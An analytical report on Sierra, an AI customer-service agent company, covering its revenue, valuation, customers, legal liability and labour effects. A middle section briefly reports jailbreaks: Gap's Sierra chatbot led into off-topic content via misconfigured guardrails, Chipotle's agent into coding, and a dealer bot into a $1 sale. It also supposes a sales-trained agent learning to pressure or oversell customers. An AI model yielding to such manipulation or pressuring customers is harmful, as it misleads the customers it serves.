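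Sierra has not reported its losses either, but its statements imply a rough limit on its net spending by May. Sierra wrote then that it had more than $1 billion to invest, including the new $950 million. Sacra puts the total it had raised at $1.58 billion. If all of that money went to the company, Sierra had spent at most about $580 million more than its customers had paid it, and it may have spent far less. A growing company that collects yearly payments in advance can also have healthy cash while losing money, because the payments arrive before most of the costs.

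Renewals are the best test of whether customers think the agents are worth the price. With $400 million of ARR, Sierra has to sell $40 million of new business a year to stay the same size if its renewal rate is 90%, and $120 million if it is 70%.

However, a published renewal rate would reveal little yet. Sierra's contracts last at least 12 months, according to Taylor, and its ARR was only $100 million in November 2025. So about three-quarters of today's ARR comes from agreements too recent to have come up for renewal, except for additions to older contracts that expire with the original. The first renewals of contracts signed in Sierra's record quarter are due from August 2027, or later for multi-year contracts.

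Sierra also hasn't disclosed how much it depends on its largest customers. It says it has hundreds of customers. If it had 400, they would pay an average of $1 million a year, but the amounts probably vary widely, since the customers include both OluKai and JPMorgan Chase. If ten customers paid $20 million each, they would supply half of Sierra's ARR, and losing one would reduce it by 5%. The February post attributed a "step change" in the business to adoption across the Fortune 20, the twenty largest American companies by revenue, which suggests that the biggest accounts matter a great deal. By then, one in four customers had revenue of more than $10 billion, up from one in five in November.

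If Sierra lists its shares, it will have to publish audited revenue, margins and losses, and name or at least describe any customer that supplies a tenth of its revenue. Taylor told CNBC in May that a listing was "definitely in our future", Quartz reported. In August, Sierra hired Julia Brau Donnelly as finance chief, a job she previously held at Pinterest, a listed company.

### "Almost half of the Fortune 50"

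Stanciuc reported in November 2026 that, according to Sierra, almost half of the Fortune 50 are customers. The Fortune 50 are the fifty largest American companies by revenue, so that is about 24 companies at most. 杨 wrote that Sierra served nearly half of the Fortune 500, which would be about ten times as many.

Companies of that size usually examine a supplier's security and finances before letting it work with their customers, so a startup that has passed more than twenty of these reviews has some advantage over one that has passed none. But a company counts as a customer whether it uses Sierra for every call it receives or only for one product line in one state, so Sierra's claim doesn't establish how much revenue these companies provide. If 24 companies paid $500,000 each, they would supply $12 million, or 3% of Sierra's ARR. At $10 million each, they would supply $240 million, or 60%.

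The number of Fortune 50 companies among Sierra's customers has also changed much less than its ARR. Around the second anniversary of its launch, Sierra put the number at 20, or 40% of the Fortune 50. In May and again in August it wrote "over 40%", while SiliconANGLE reported "nearly half" in May. So Sierra gained perhaps four of these companies while its ARR rose from about $150 million to $400 million. Unless those four signed enormous contracts, most of the growth came from existing customers spending more or from companies outside the Fortune 50.

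In November 2025, Sierra wrote that its customers serve more than 95% of Black Friday shoppers. That counts everyone who buys from a retailer that uses Sierra, including people who never contact customer service. By February, Sierra was claiming that agents built on its platform "touch" over 95% of US shoppers, which sounds like a count of conversations. Sierra gave no number of conversations to support the stronger wording, and neither claim indicates how much the retailers pay.

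## December 2025 to November 2026: what the agents did in use

In December 2025 someone got the chatbot on Gap's website to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. The chatbot ran on Sierra's software, and Sierra apologized to Gap, according to The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*. This kind of manipulation, in which a user words messages to get around a language model's limits, is called a jailbreak.

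Sierra's head of communications, Rachel Whetstone, blamed a "bad actor" who had been trying to jailbreak the agents of more than a dozen Sierra clients. According to EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, she said Sierra's abuse detection had stopped every attempt except the one on Gap, where someone had "inadvertently misconfigured" the guardrails. Sierra corrected the settings, and the agent stayed online.

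This account comes entirely from Sierra. If it is right, the detection software worked wherever staff had set it up properly, and a setup mistake is easier to fix than a model that can't recognize abuse. But Sierra has hundreds of clients, each with its own settings, so it could repeat the mistake with any of them. A company considering Sierra would want to know how long Gap's agent ran with the wrong settings and whether software now checks every client's settings before release.

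Other companies have had similar lapses. In February 2026 the Australian supermarket Woolworths' agent began talking about its mother, probably because staff had written lines to make it more personable. In March a user got Chipotle's agent to answer coding questions. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) treats such episodes as minor embarrassments unless they involve prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. Sierra's agents handle two of these, refunds and personal data, every day.

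### Who answers for an agent's mistakes

The leading case is still *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the airline lost in February 2024 at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, a bereaved passenger, to buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterward. Another page of the airline's website said that it didn't give the discount after travel.

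Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Applying the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, the tribunal found that the airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on a false statement and lost money, and did not have to check one part of the website against another. The award was about C$812, including interest and fees.

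The decision doesn't bind other courts. But it needed no special law about AI, so a court elsewhere could easily reason the same way.

Moffatt differs from someone who tricks an agent because Moffatt reasonably relied on its answer. In 2023 a man got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a car for $1, and the dealer refused to honor the deal. He would have struggled to convince a court that he believed the offer. Although the conversation would not go viral, a customer who asks an honest question about refunds and gets a wrong answer has a much better claim.

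The customer's claim is normally against the company, and whether the company can recover the money from Sierra depends on their contract. Outcome-based pricing offers little protection, because getting back a fee of a dollar or two would barely offset a $500 refund that an agent wrongly promised.

Newer rules cover disclosure and access to a human. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design conversational systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A Spanish law passed in December 2025 gives customers of large companies the right to speak to a person, and gave the companies a year to comply. These rules may help customers avoid relying on a bad answer, but they don't establish whether the company has to honor it.

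### Taking card payments

Customers often need to pay during a service call, and companies used to transfer them to an employee or a separate phone menu. The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, restricts which people and systems can handle card numbers. An ordinary AI agent has trouble complying because its software records conversations and passes text among many systems.

Sierra's *An industry first* describes how Sierra keeps the card number from the agent. Once the customer agrees to pay, a separate secure system takes over the call and plays fixed prompts. The customer types the card number on the phone's keypad, and the number goes straight to the company's payment processor. The agent receives only the last four digits and confirmation that the payment succeeded, then returns to the call. In a chat, the customer fills in a secure form instead.

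Sierra reports that its clients complete thousands of payments a day this way. SiriusXM uses the system for customers who call to pay a balance or replace an expired card. Stanciuc notes that Sierra's agents can also take card payments through the payments company Stripe.

This design reduces the risk of leaking card numbers, but the agent can still charge the wrong amount. Suppose a patient asks to split a $300 medical bill into three payments and the agent sets up three payments of $300. The patient would overpay by $600. Code can prevent this by taking the balance from the billing system and checking that the installments add up to it. A wrong payment takes the customer's money immediately, unlike a wrong answer about a bill, which does no harm until someone acts on it. Sacra warns that a data breach or compliance failure in payments would cost far more than a misconfigured support agent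 like Gap's.

### Calls and messages over weeks

Sierra's early agents mostly answered people who had contacted a company. Horizon, which Sierra launched in July 2026, lets agents make the first contact and follow up for days, weeks or months. Sierra offers it for work such as selling insurance, arranging loans and getting an insurer's approval for medical treatment.

The software collects the history of a case, including earlier calls and texts. Between contacts, a model uses this history to decide what to do next, such as calling, texting or waiting. Sierra's *The next Horizon in agents* describes one early user, an American healthcare provider that schedules referrals to specialists. A single appointment can take dozens of calls and texts with the patient and both doctors' offices. The company using the agent decides which steps need an employee's approval and where the agent must use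 exact wording, and can look up why the agent contacted someone.

Sierra's *The follow-up is the sale* gives a longer, illustrative example with no sales figures. Anne saves a car insurance quote on a Saturday evening. Within minutes she gets a text from the insurer's agent, which introduces itself as AI. On Tuesday she asks whether the policy covers a rental car while hers is in the shop. It doesn't, and the agent shows her how adding the cover would change the price. She wants to discuss it with her partner. The agent writes again on Friday afternoon, and that night she asks some final questions by phone and buys the policy.

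Suppose the agent had wrongly told Anne on Tuesday that the policy covered a rental. The mistake would be in the case history, so the agent might repeat it on Friday. Anne would buy the policy, and Sierra would earn its fee if its contract paid per sale. No one would notice the error until Anne had an accident, perhaps a year later. She could then make much the same argument against the insurer as Moffatt did against Air Canada.

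Sierra says a Horizon agent learns from each sale or rejection how to do better with the next customer. If sales are the only measure of success, the agent may learn to wear people down or offer them more cover than they need, which can harm them even if everything it says is true. An insurer could check for this by also tracking complaints, requests to stop and policies canceled in the first few months.

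Outbound calls also carry a legal risk that grows with volume. The US Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under federal telephone law, so a company generally needs a person's consent before calling with one. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call. An agent working from a faulty contact list could call 10,000 people without their consent in a day, before anyone had read a complaint, and the company could face $5 million in claims.

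Horizon agents can also ask to see a customer's bank account through Plaid, which connects apps to banks. PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* reports that the customer must consent to each connection, that software checks the agent's replies for compliance problems, and that an employee can step in during the conversation. With account data, an agent arranging a loan could check someone's income without asking for paperwork. It could also mistake a one-time deposit for salary and steer the person toward a loan they can't afford.

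### Customers who send their own agents

Some customers now have AI agents of their own. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) describes a service that phones businesses for its subscribers, negotiates their bills and books appointments. A month earlier, Guardian Life's technology chief had warned that AI agents were already calling insurers, according to Insurance Business's *AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief* (2026).

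Sierra and Meta announced the Personal Agent Protocol, known as Poppy, on 6 October 2026 and released version 1.0 on 13 November. Online, companies have usually had to either block a customer's personal agent or let it sign in with the customer's password and do anything the customer could. Sierra and Meta designed Poppy to allow a level of access between the two.

A participating company puts a small file at a standard address on its website. The customer's agent reads the file to find out how to connect, which may be through web pages, a direct data connection or the company's own agent. The protocol's official site, Personal Agent Protocol, gives the example of a hotel where any agent can search for rooms. To let the agent see a reservation, the customer signs in on the hotel's own page and chooses whether the agent may view the account, make changes or both. The sign-in uses OAuth, a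 common method of giving an app limited access to an account without sharing the password. The hotel can also require the customer's approval before the agent books a room.

Meta's personal agent, Muse, looks for the file on every site it visits, and Shopify publishes one for every store on its platform. *個人代理協議Poppy 1.0登場 Shopify與銀行巨頭搶先支援AI串接* (葉, 2026) lists other early users. The financial company Mercury lets personal agents check balances and start payments, and Turkish Airlines lets them manage bookings.

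Some of this adoption was incomplete at launch. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, reports that a check on 17 November found version 0.4 files at Mercury and three Shopify stores. Version 0.4 is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent built only for 1.0 could not use those files. Shops may also have to support more than one standard. Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, noted that Stripe and Shopify had already joined a rival protocol run by Visa.

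Personal agents create a new kind of mistake, in which the company's agent correctly carries out a mistaken request. Suppose a traveler tells a personal agent to cancel Thursday's hotel room, but it asks the hotel's agent to cancel Tuesday's. The hotel's agent does so, and the hotel may pay for a successful resolution. The hotel can show that the traveler let the personal agent make changes, but it may have no proof that the traveler approved this one. Digitally signed approvals and payments tied to them would help, but both are still on the protocol's list of future features.

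Neely (2026) observed in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that a protocol can specify who is allowed in without settling who is responsible when an agent gets something wrong. PYMNTS reported that users bear legal responsibility for Grok's calls. A draft US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would put more of the responsibility on providers of personal agents. Senator Warner's office (2026) wrote in a summary of the bill that an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards must act in a "fiduciary-like manner", which roughly means putting the user's interests first.

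### Results at named companies

Sierra and its clients have published many figures on the agents' performance, and the table gives six of the more specific ones. Neither Sierra nor its clients have reported assigning customers to the agent at random, which would be the best way to measure the agent's effect.

| Where | Published figure | Compared with | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian, dental calls | About 1 million calls a year | Nothing, because this is a plan | Any result |
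| Redfin, home search | Users 47% more likely to request a tour or another service | People using standard search | Whether the search tool caused the difference |
| Blue Shield of California, phone support | Satisfaction of 4.4 out of 5 | No comparison given | How many callers gave a score |
| Cigna, phone support | Identity checks take 80% less time | Apparently the earlier process | Whether more problems get solved |
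| Singtel, customer service | Resolution rate above 70% | No comparison given | How many customers had to call again |
| Unnamed healthcare provider | Mammogram bookings doubled | No details given | How many women had the exam |

Guardian signed a multiyear contract with Sierra in November 2026. Sierra's agents will handle payments, questions about claims, and calls to check dental benefits. Guardian says it wants faster answers but has set no public targets, Dina reported. The million calls are evidence that a large insurer trusts Sierra with a lot of work, but it will take at least several months to learn how well the agents do it.

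Redfin, which lists homes for sale, has a Sierra-built tool that lets people describe the home they want in ordinary language. In its own early testing, Redfin found that people who used the tool viewed nearly twice as many listings and were 47% more likely to request "home tours or other homebuying services". Sierra mentioned only tour requests when it cited the 47% figure. Redfin later wrote that users saved, toured and shared homes about 60% more often than non-users.

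Serious buyers may be more willing to try a new search tool, which would bias both comparisons. Suppose that 10% of serious buyers and 2% of casual browsers request a tour, whichever search they use. If serious buyers make up 40% of the people using the new tool but only 20% of those using standard search, 5.2% of the first group and 3.6% of the second will request a tour. Users of the new tool would then be 44% more likely to request a tour even though the tool had no effect. Redfin could settle the question by withholding the tool from a random group and comparing that group with everyone offered the tool, not just those who used it.

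Blue Shield's agent answers calls from members covered through one large national employer. Sacra reported its score of 4.4, which comes from thousands of conversations. That many ratings make the average precise, but it may not represent callers who didn't answer the survey. If 200 of every 1,000 callers answer and give an average of 4.4, and the other 800 would have given 3.5, the average for all callers would be about 3.7. The score would also be more informative alongside one for the insurer's human staff on similar calls.

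The figures for Cigna and Singtel come from Sierra's announcement of its May funding round, as summarized in Nicastro's *Sierra Raises $950M at $15B Valuation, Eyes Transformation Beyond Customer Support*. If an identity check used to take two minutes, an 80% cut saves the caller 96 seconds. Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026) points out that this time saving doesn't show whether Cigna settled a claim or whether a member got care sooner.

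The mammogram result bears most directly on health. Bavor told a conference in November that an agent had contacted patients overdue for screening, asked when they were free, checked three nearby clinics and followed up with an appointment and reminders. But some patients miss appointments, and those who book only after several messages may miss more. For example, if bookings rose from 100 to 200, and 80 of the original 100 patients attended but only 50 of the additional 100, completed exams would rise by 63%, from 80 to 130. That would still be an excellent result, and the provider could confirm it from its own records.

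### What customers and other companies report

Independent evidence on AI customer service is less favorable than the sellers' figures, though much of it is weak. In 2025 Qualtrics, which sells customer-survey software, surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service said they got no benefit, almost four times the rate for AI uses in general. The survey covered all kinds of chatbots, including old and badly made ones, and people tend to remember their worst calls. Qualtrics also didn't ask the same people to rate human service, which many would have criticized too.

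Companies that use the technology report better results. Nicastro cites a 2025 survey by the trade publication CMSWire, in which organizations with autonomous AI systems reported a 19% increase in problems solved at the first contact. Of these figures, this one comes closest to measuring repeat contacts. But it is self-reported, and the companies may have missed customers who got in touch again through a different channel.

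The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 employees. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but kept the AI assistant for most conversations.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice agent, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologized and reversed the cuts, admitting it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the jobs. The case illustrates why a company should track the total number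 of calls reaching its staff before cutting jobs.

These two reversals don't show how often companies regret such cuts, because cuts that go smoothly attract less attention. They also involved earlier agents than those on sale in late 2026.

### Call center employment

The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

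Employers could have reduced staff by that much without laying anyone off. A 5.3% fall over almost three years is a little under 2% a year. Contrary Research puts annual staff turnover in call centers above 20%, so employers would have needed to leave only about one in ten vacancies unfilled.

The industry has kept growing in the Philippines, one of its centers. The country's industry association says member firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). The figure includes firms that do other office work for foreign companies, so jobs answering phones may have grown more slowly. Both reports could also be right about phone work if companies in rich countries closed call centers at home and moved some of the jobs to Manila.

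Relocation is one reason not to attribute the whole global decline to AI. Companies also hired heavily during the pandemic, and more customers now solve simple problems in an app. Guardian, for example, transferred its center in India and nearly 2,000 employees to the outsourcing firm HCLTech in July 2026, four months before it hired Sierra. If Guardian reports fewer employees next year, the transfer will explain much of the drop.

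*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, comes closest to isolating AI's effect. It uses American payroll records to compare similar workers in jobs that AI can do to different degrees. In August 2025 it reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, which include customer service, had fallen 13% relative to the least exposed. The comparison adjusts for changes that affected a whole firm, such as a bad year for sales. Older workers in the same occupations did not suffer a similar decline. This makes AI a likely cause of reduced hiring, but the researchers could not observe which employers had adopted it.

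In October 2025, Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders, and only 20% said they had reduced staff because of AI. Many others were handling more requests with the same number of people, which would slow future hiring without counting as a cut.

Sierra can account for only a small part of the worldwide decline. Sacra estimates that it had $26 million in ARR at the end of 2024, a year after employment began to fall. Its ARR is now $400 million. If all of that came from resolutions at an assumed $1.50 each, its agents would be resolving about 267 million requests a year. An employee who handles 50 requests a day for 220 days a year handles 11,000, so the agents would be doing the work of about 24,000 people. Contrary Research counts more than 17 million call center workers worldwide, so a 5.3% decline would be about 900,000 jobs.

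Call center workers who leave their jobs often end up worse off, whatever the cause. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of those who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

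## 2026: rival deals and what a $30 billion price assumes

Sierra's valuation has risen almost sevenfold in two years, but its annual recurring revenue has risen about twentyfold, so investors pay much less for each dollar of that revenue than they did in 2024.

| Date | Raised | Lead investors | Valuation | ARR at the time | ARR multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $175 million | Greenoaks | $4.5 billion | Over $20 million | Up to 225 |
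| September 2025 | $350 million | Greenoaks | $10 billion | Perhaps $70 million | About 140 |
| May 2026 | $950 million | Tiger Global and GV | $15.8 billion | $150 million or $200 million | 105 or 79 |
| November 2026 | $1.75 billion | Greenoaks and Lightspeed | $30 billion | Over $400 million | Up to 75 |

Before these rounds, Sequoia and Benchmark had invested $110 million at a valuation of nearly $1 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chair's AI startup Sierra gets $4.5 billion valuation*. Unnamed sources gave Reuters the October 2024 revenue figure. Sierra didn't give its ARR when it announced the September 2025 round, so the $70 million is an estimate that assumes steady growth from $20 million in November 2024 to $100 million a year later.

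The multiple for the May round depends on which ARR figure is used. Sierra's last published ARR was $150 million, but it reached $200 million at about the time of the round. Investors normally see a company's current accounts before they pay, so they probably had in mind a multiple closer to 79, which is based on the $200 million figure.

Multiples tend to fall as a company grows, because each further doubling is harder. Sierra's multiple fell by about two-thirds between October 2024 and May 2026. It has hardly moved since, because the company's valuation has risen almost as fast as its ARR.

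Earlier investors paid high multiples of ARR, but Sierra grew fast enough that those multiples soon looked modest. The $10 billion price of September 2025 was only 25 times Sierra's ARR 14 months later. For the November 2026 investors' $30 billion price to reach the same multiple as quickly, ARR would have to grow to $1.2 billion by January 2028. Even if Sierra matched its best quarter every quarter, adding $150 million each time, ARR would reach only $1.15 billion.

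### What Salesforce paid for Fin

The most useful comparison is with Intercom, which renamed itself Fin in May 2026 after its AI agent. In June, Salesforce agreed to buy the company for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). Salesforce announced on 10 September that the purchase was complete, earlier than the November-to-January period it had originally expected (Salesforce, 2026). Stanciuc's late-November article on Sierra's round mentions only the agreement.

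Fin said in April that its ARR was $400 million (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Salesforce therefore paid nine times ARR for a company about as large as Sierra is now. Sacra estimates Fin's overall growth at 27% a year, and OnlyCFO (2026), a newsletter on software finance, estimates it at about 29%.

Fin's filed accounts show less revenue than the ARR figure might suggest. *Salesforce to buy Irish-founded tech firm Fin for $3.6bn* (Irish Times, 2026) reported 2025 revenue of $283 million and a loss of $25.2 million for the same year. *Irish tech unicorn Fin acquired by Salesforce in €3.1bn deal* (Irish Examiner) reported about the same revenue, €246 million, but dated it to 2024.

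The accounts are more likely for 2024, which fits the reported ARR much better. If ARR grew 27% to reach $400 million in April 2026, it was about $315 million in April 2025, so the company should have earned more than $283 million in 2025. Accounts for 2024 would also show the company growing only about 8% a year before its AI agent became a large part of the business.

That agent had ARR of just over $100 million in April and was growing at 350% a year, according to the company. The company also reported that Fin was settling more than two million requests a week, which at the list price of $0.99 comes to about $103 million a year. The match suggests that this part of Fin's ARR is recent usage projected over a year, which customers haven't committed to maintain. Hwang (2026), in *Why is Salesforce buying Intercom (Fin)?*, called such revenue lower in quality because it varies with the season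 and is hard to predict.

The other $300 million came mostly from the older help desk software, which Fin sells by the seat to companies whose employees answer customers. According to Everest Group's *Salesforce built the foundation, Fin brings the intelligence*, only 8,000 of the company's 30,000 customers used the AI agent. The help desk competes directly with Salesforce's Service Cloud, so Salesforce may not want to keep it for long.

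OnlyCFO therefore split the price. If the older help desk software was worth two to three times its ARR, it accounted for $600 million to $900 million. That leaves $2.7 billion to $3 billion for the agent, or 27 to 30 times its ARR. If Salesforce considered the older software worthless, the agent cost 36 times its ARR. The split is an outsider's guess at Salesforce's reasoning, and the multiple for the older software is an assumption. But some split is surely right, since a buyer would not pay as much for a dollar of slow-growing revenue as for a dollar of revenue that more than quadruples in a year.

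### Decagon, Parloa and Wonderful

Decagon is more similar to Sierra. Both companies started in 2023, sell AI agents to large businesses and have no older product to protect. Decagon's customers include Delta Air Lines and Ticketmaster, and investors valued it at $4.5 billion in early 2026.

*AI Agent 新創 Decagon 傳洽談出售，ServiceNow 考慮出手* (何, 2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Decagon had hired an investment bank and held early talks with possible buyers. One was supposedly ServiceNow, whose software runs companies' internal IT support. ServiceNow denied any interest on 13 October, according to *ServiceNow Denies Reports of Takeover Interest in AI Agent Startup Decagon* (PYMNTS, 2026). Decagon could still be for sale. The same report said Decagon might raise money instead. The company seems to have announced neither a sale nor a new round by early December.

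Decagon's search for a buyer isn't necessarily a sign of trouble, since Sacra estimates that its annualized revenue rose from $44 million at the end of 2025 to $100 million in August 2026. Large companies have also been paying well for young AI businesses. 何 cites Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face for $12.9 billion and Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter for about $8 billion. Decagon's founders may think this is a good time to sell, or they may doubt that they can catch a competitor four times their size.

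Investors also paid high multiples for two smaller rivals. Parloa raised $350 million in January at a $3 billion valuation, and Wonderful raised $550 million in September at $5 billion. The revenue and growth figures below for Decagon, Parloa and Wonderful come from Sacra, and those for Decagon and Wonderful are estimates. Growth rates for Sierra and Decagon are annualized.

| Company | Deal in 2026 | Value | ARR or annualized revenue | Yearly growth | Multiple |
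|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra | Minority stake, November | $30 billion | $400 million | About 340% | 75 |
| Wonderful | Minority stake, September | $5 billion | $70 million | Unknown | 71 |
| Parloa | Minority stake, January | $3 billion | $52 million | 117% | 58 |
| Decagon | Minority stake, early 2026 | $4.5 billion | $100 million in August | About 240% | 45 |
| Fin | Whole company, June | $3.6 billion | $400 million | 27% | 9 |

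Decagon's revenue multiple of 45 is too low for a fair comparison because it uses a valuation from early in the year and revenue from August. Based on its revenue of $44 million at the end of 2025, the multiple was about 100.

### Why Sierra costs eight times as much as Fin

Growth explains a large part of the gap. If each company keeps growing at its present rate for one more year, Fin's ARR will reach $508 million and Sierra's about $1.76 billion. The two prices would then be 7 and 17 times next year's ARR, and the gap would shrink from eightfold to less than two and a half times. If Sierra instead adds $150 million a quarter and reaches $1 billion, which is a more cautious forecast, the gap would be fourfold.

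Fin grows slowly overall because of its older software, so the software is another way of looking at the same difference. Leaving it out raises Fin's multiple from 9 to between 27 and 36. Sierra's multiple of 75 is still at least twice as high, even though Fin's agent was growing about as fast as Sierra. Size doesn't explain the remaining gap either. When Sierra had $100 million of ARR, as Fin's agent did in April, investors had recently valued it at $10 billion, roughly three times what Salesforce appears to have paid for the agent.

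Sierra's customers are much larger than Fin's. Fin's 30,000 customers pay an average of about $13,000 a year each, while Sierra's would pay an average of $1 million if it had 400. A large customer can multiply its spending by extending the agent from one product line to the whole company, and Sierra's recent growth seems to have come partly from customers doing this. Customer size therefore probably raised the price, but it is unclear by how much, because it also contributes to the growth that investors are already paying for.

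The founders' reputations influenced Sierra's valuation most at the start, when there was little else to value. Four named customers could not have justified a valuation of nearly $1 billion. Reuters took the $4.5 billion price as a sign that investors would pay high multiples for AI companies with established founders. GV, which co-led the May round, argued more specifically that Taylor and Bavor have the standing to win over very large companies. If so, the benefit should already show up in sales, and investors who paid extra for the founders on top of 340% growth would partly be counting the same advantage twice.

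The last difference is that Salesforce bought a whole company, while Sierra's investors bought a small part of one. A buyer that takes control usually pays more per share, since it can combine the two businesses and cut duplicated costs, which makes Salesforce's low multiple more surprising. But a startup can sell 6% of its shares to the most optimistic investors, who often get a liquidation preference. Salesforce had to pay for all of Fin and had no such protection.

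Fin's owners also had good reasons to accept. Investors had last valued the company at $1.3 billion. OnlyCFO thinks it might have sold for $800 million in late 2023, when its revenue had almost stopped growing. Hwang suspects that the founders were already seeking a sale in March 2026, when they borrowed $250 million instead of issuing new shares. The loan is weak evidence of this, because companies borrow for many reasons.

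All four minority deals in the table have high multiples, and the one full sale, Fin's, has a low one. But Fin differs from the other companies in so many ways that its sale can't show how much the type of deal matters. A sale of Decagon would be more informative. A price of $6 billion, or 60 times August's revenue, would suggest that companies buying a whole business with their own money agree with Sierra's investors, while a price of $2 billion would suggest that investors in the private rounds have paid too much.

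### How much Sierra has to grow

A company can't keep a multiple of 75 once its growth slows. Working backward from a more ordinary multiple shows how much growth the investors are paying for in advance. Take ten, slightly more than Salesforce paid for Fin:

ARR needed = valuation ÷ multiple = $30 billion ÷ 10 = $3 billion

That is 7.5 times Sierra's present ARR. The time it takes depends on the growth rate:

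years needed = ln(ARR needed ÷ present ARR) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

The growth factor is 2 if ARR doubles every year and 1.27 if it grows 27% a year. The table also includes a case in which Sierra adds the same amount of ARR every quarter, which can be calculated by simple division.

| How ARR grows | Time to $3 billion | Time to $9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every five months, as it did from May to October 2026 | 15 months | 22 months |
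| Doubles every year | 2.9 years | 4.5 years |
| Rises by $150 million every quarter | 4.3 years | 14.3 years |
| Grows 27% a year, as Fin's did | 8.4 years | 13 years |

If Sierra had $3 billion of ARR and were valued at ten times ARR, it would be worth $30 billion and the November investors would have made nothing. To triple their money at that multiple, they would need Sierra to reach $9 billion of ARR. Over five years, that is a return of about 25% a year, which is a reasonable aim for an investment this risky.

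Halving the multiple doubles the ARR required, so ARR has to double one more time. In the row where ARR doubles yearly, a multiple of five instead of ten adds one year to each time, and a multiple of 20 takes one year off.

The multiple would also vary by row. If Sierra reached $3 billion in ARR in 15 months, it would still be growing very fast and investors would pay far more than ten times ARR, so the fast cases are better for investors than the table shows. The multiple of ten is most realistic in the bottom row, since Fin sold for nine times ARR at that growth rate. In that case, investors would wait more than eight years to break even.

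Issuing new shares raises the target further by diluting existing investors. If investors in Sierra's last four rounds bought only new shares, and each valuation included the new money, the four rounds reduced the stake of anyone who held shares before them by about 18%. Grants to staff would have reduced it more. If the November investors' stake also shrinks by 18% before they sell, Sierra has to be worth about $110 billion for them to triple their money. At ten times annual recurring revenue, that valuation requires $11 billion of such revenue.

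Even a price of ten times revenue makes sense only for a healthy business. Salesforce's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, was 22.8% in its latest quarter, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). At the same margin, Sierra would earn $684 million in operating profit on $3 billion of revenue, and a $30 billion valuation would be about 44 times that profit. Investors would pay that much only if they expected much more growth.

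Doubling every year for three years would be a sharp slowdown for Sierra, but few software companies of its size have managed it. Salesforce's Agentforce, a larger business in the same market, had $1.2 billion of ARR in the quarter that ended in April 2026, three times as much as a year earlier. This suggests that demand for AI agents can support rapid growth at that scale, although Agentforce could sell to Salesforce's existing customers.

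### Labor budgets and large customers

The main argument for the price is that Sierra competes for the money companies spend on people, which is much more than they spend on software. Taylor estimates customer service spending at $400 billion a year, almost nine times the revenue Salesforce expects this fiscal year from all its products. ARR of $9 billion would be little more than 2% of that $400 billion.

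That share makes the target look easier than it is, because an agent costs much less than the work it replaces. Suppose sellers charge $1.50 for an agent to handle a request that would have cost $10 in staff time. If agents took over all $400 billion of work at that rate, sellers would receive a total of $60 billion, and Sierra would need 15% of it to reach $9 billion. If the staff cost were only $5, the total would be $120 billion and Sierra would need 7.5%. Either share is possible for a market leader, but neither is small.

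Sierra can also look for revenue outside customer service. Its announcement of the May round described agents that sell insurance, arrange mortgages and handle billing between hospitals and insurers. Sierra has not said how much of its ARR comes from this work, so outsiders can't tell whether it is already a substantial business.

The evidence on large customers is stronger. GV wrote in May that more than 30% of Sierra's customers had yearly revenue above $10 billion, up from just over 20% when Sierra raised money the previous September. These companies have the most requests to automate, and many use the agents in only part of their business. They also seem to launch faster than cautious buyers normally do. According to Sierra, the department store Nordstrom launched a voice agent in five weeks, Cigna took eight weeks and Singtel ten. Short launches matter to the price because they take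 less of Sierra's engineers' time, and Sierra can't reach $3 billion by hiring in proportion to its sales.

Sierra also wrote in May that its agents were "powering billions of customer interactions", but that figure can't be used to estimate how much of the market it has already won. Its ARR was then about $200 million, so two billion interactions in a year would have brought in only 10 cents each. Unless Sierra charges far less than its rivals' published prices, an interaction must be something smaller than a resolved request, perhaps a single message.

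### Falling prices and Salesforce's reach

If competition lowered prices, Sierra would need to resolve more customer requests to earn the same revenue. At $1.50 per resolution, $3 billion of ARR requires two billion resolutions a year, 7.5 times the number implied by Sierra's current ARR at that price. If the price halved, Sierra would need four billion, or 15 times the current number. Some small sellers already charge a tenth of the $1.50 price. Large companies may not trust these sellers with bank accounts or insurance claims, but can still cite their prices when negotiating with Sierra.

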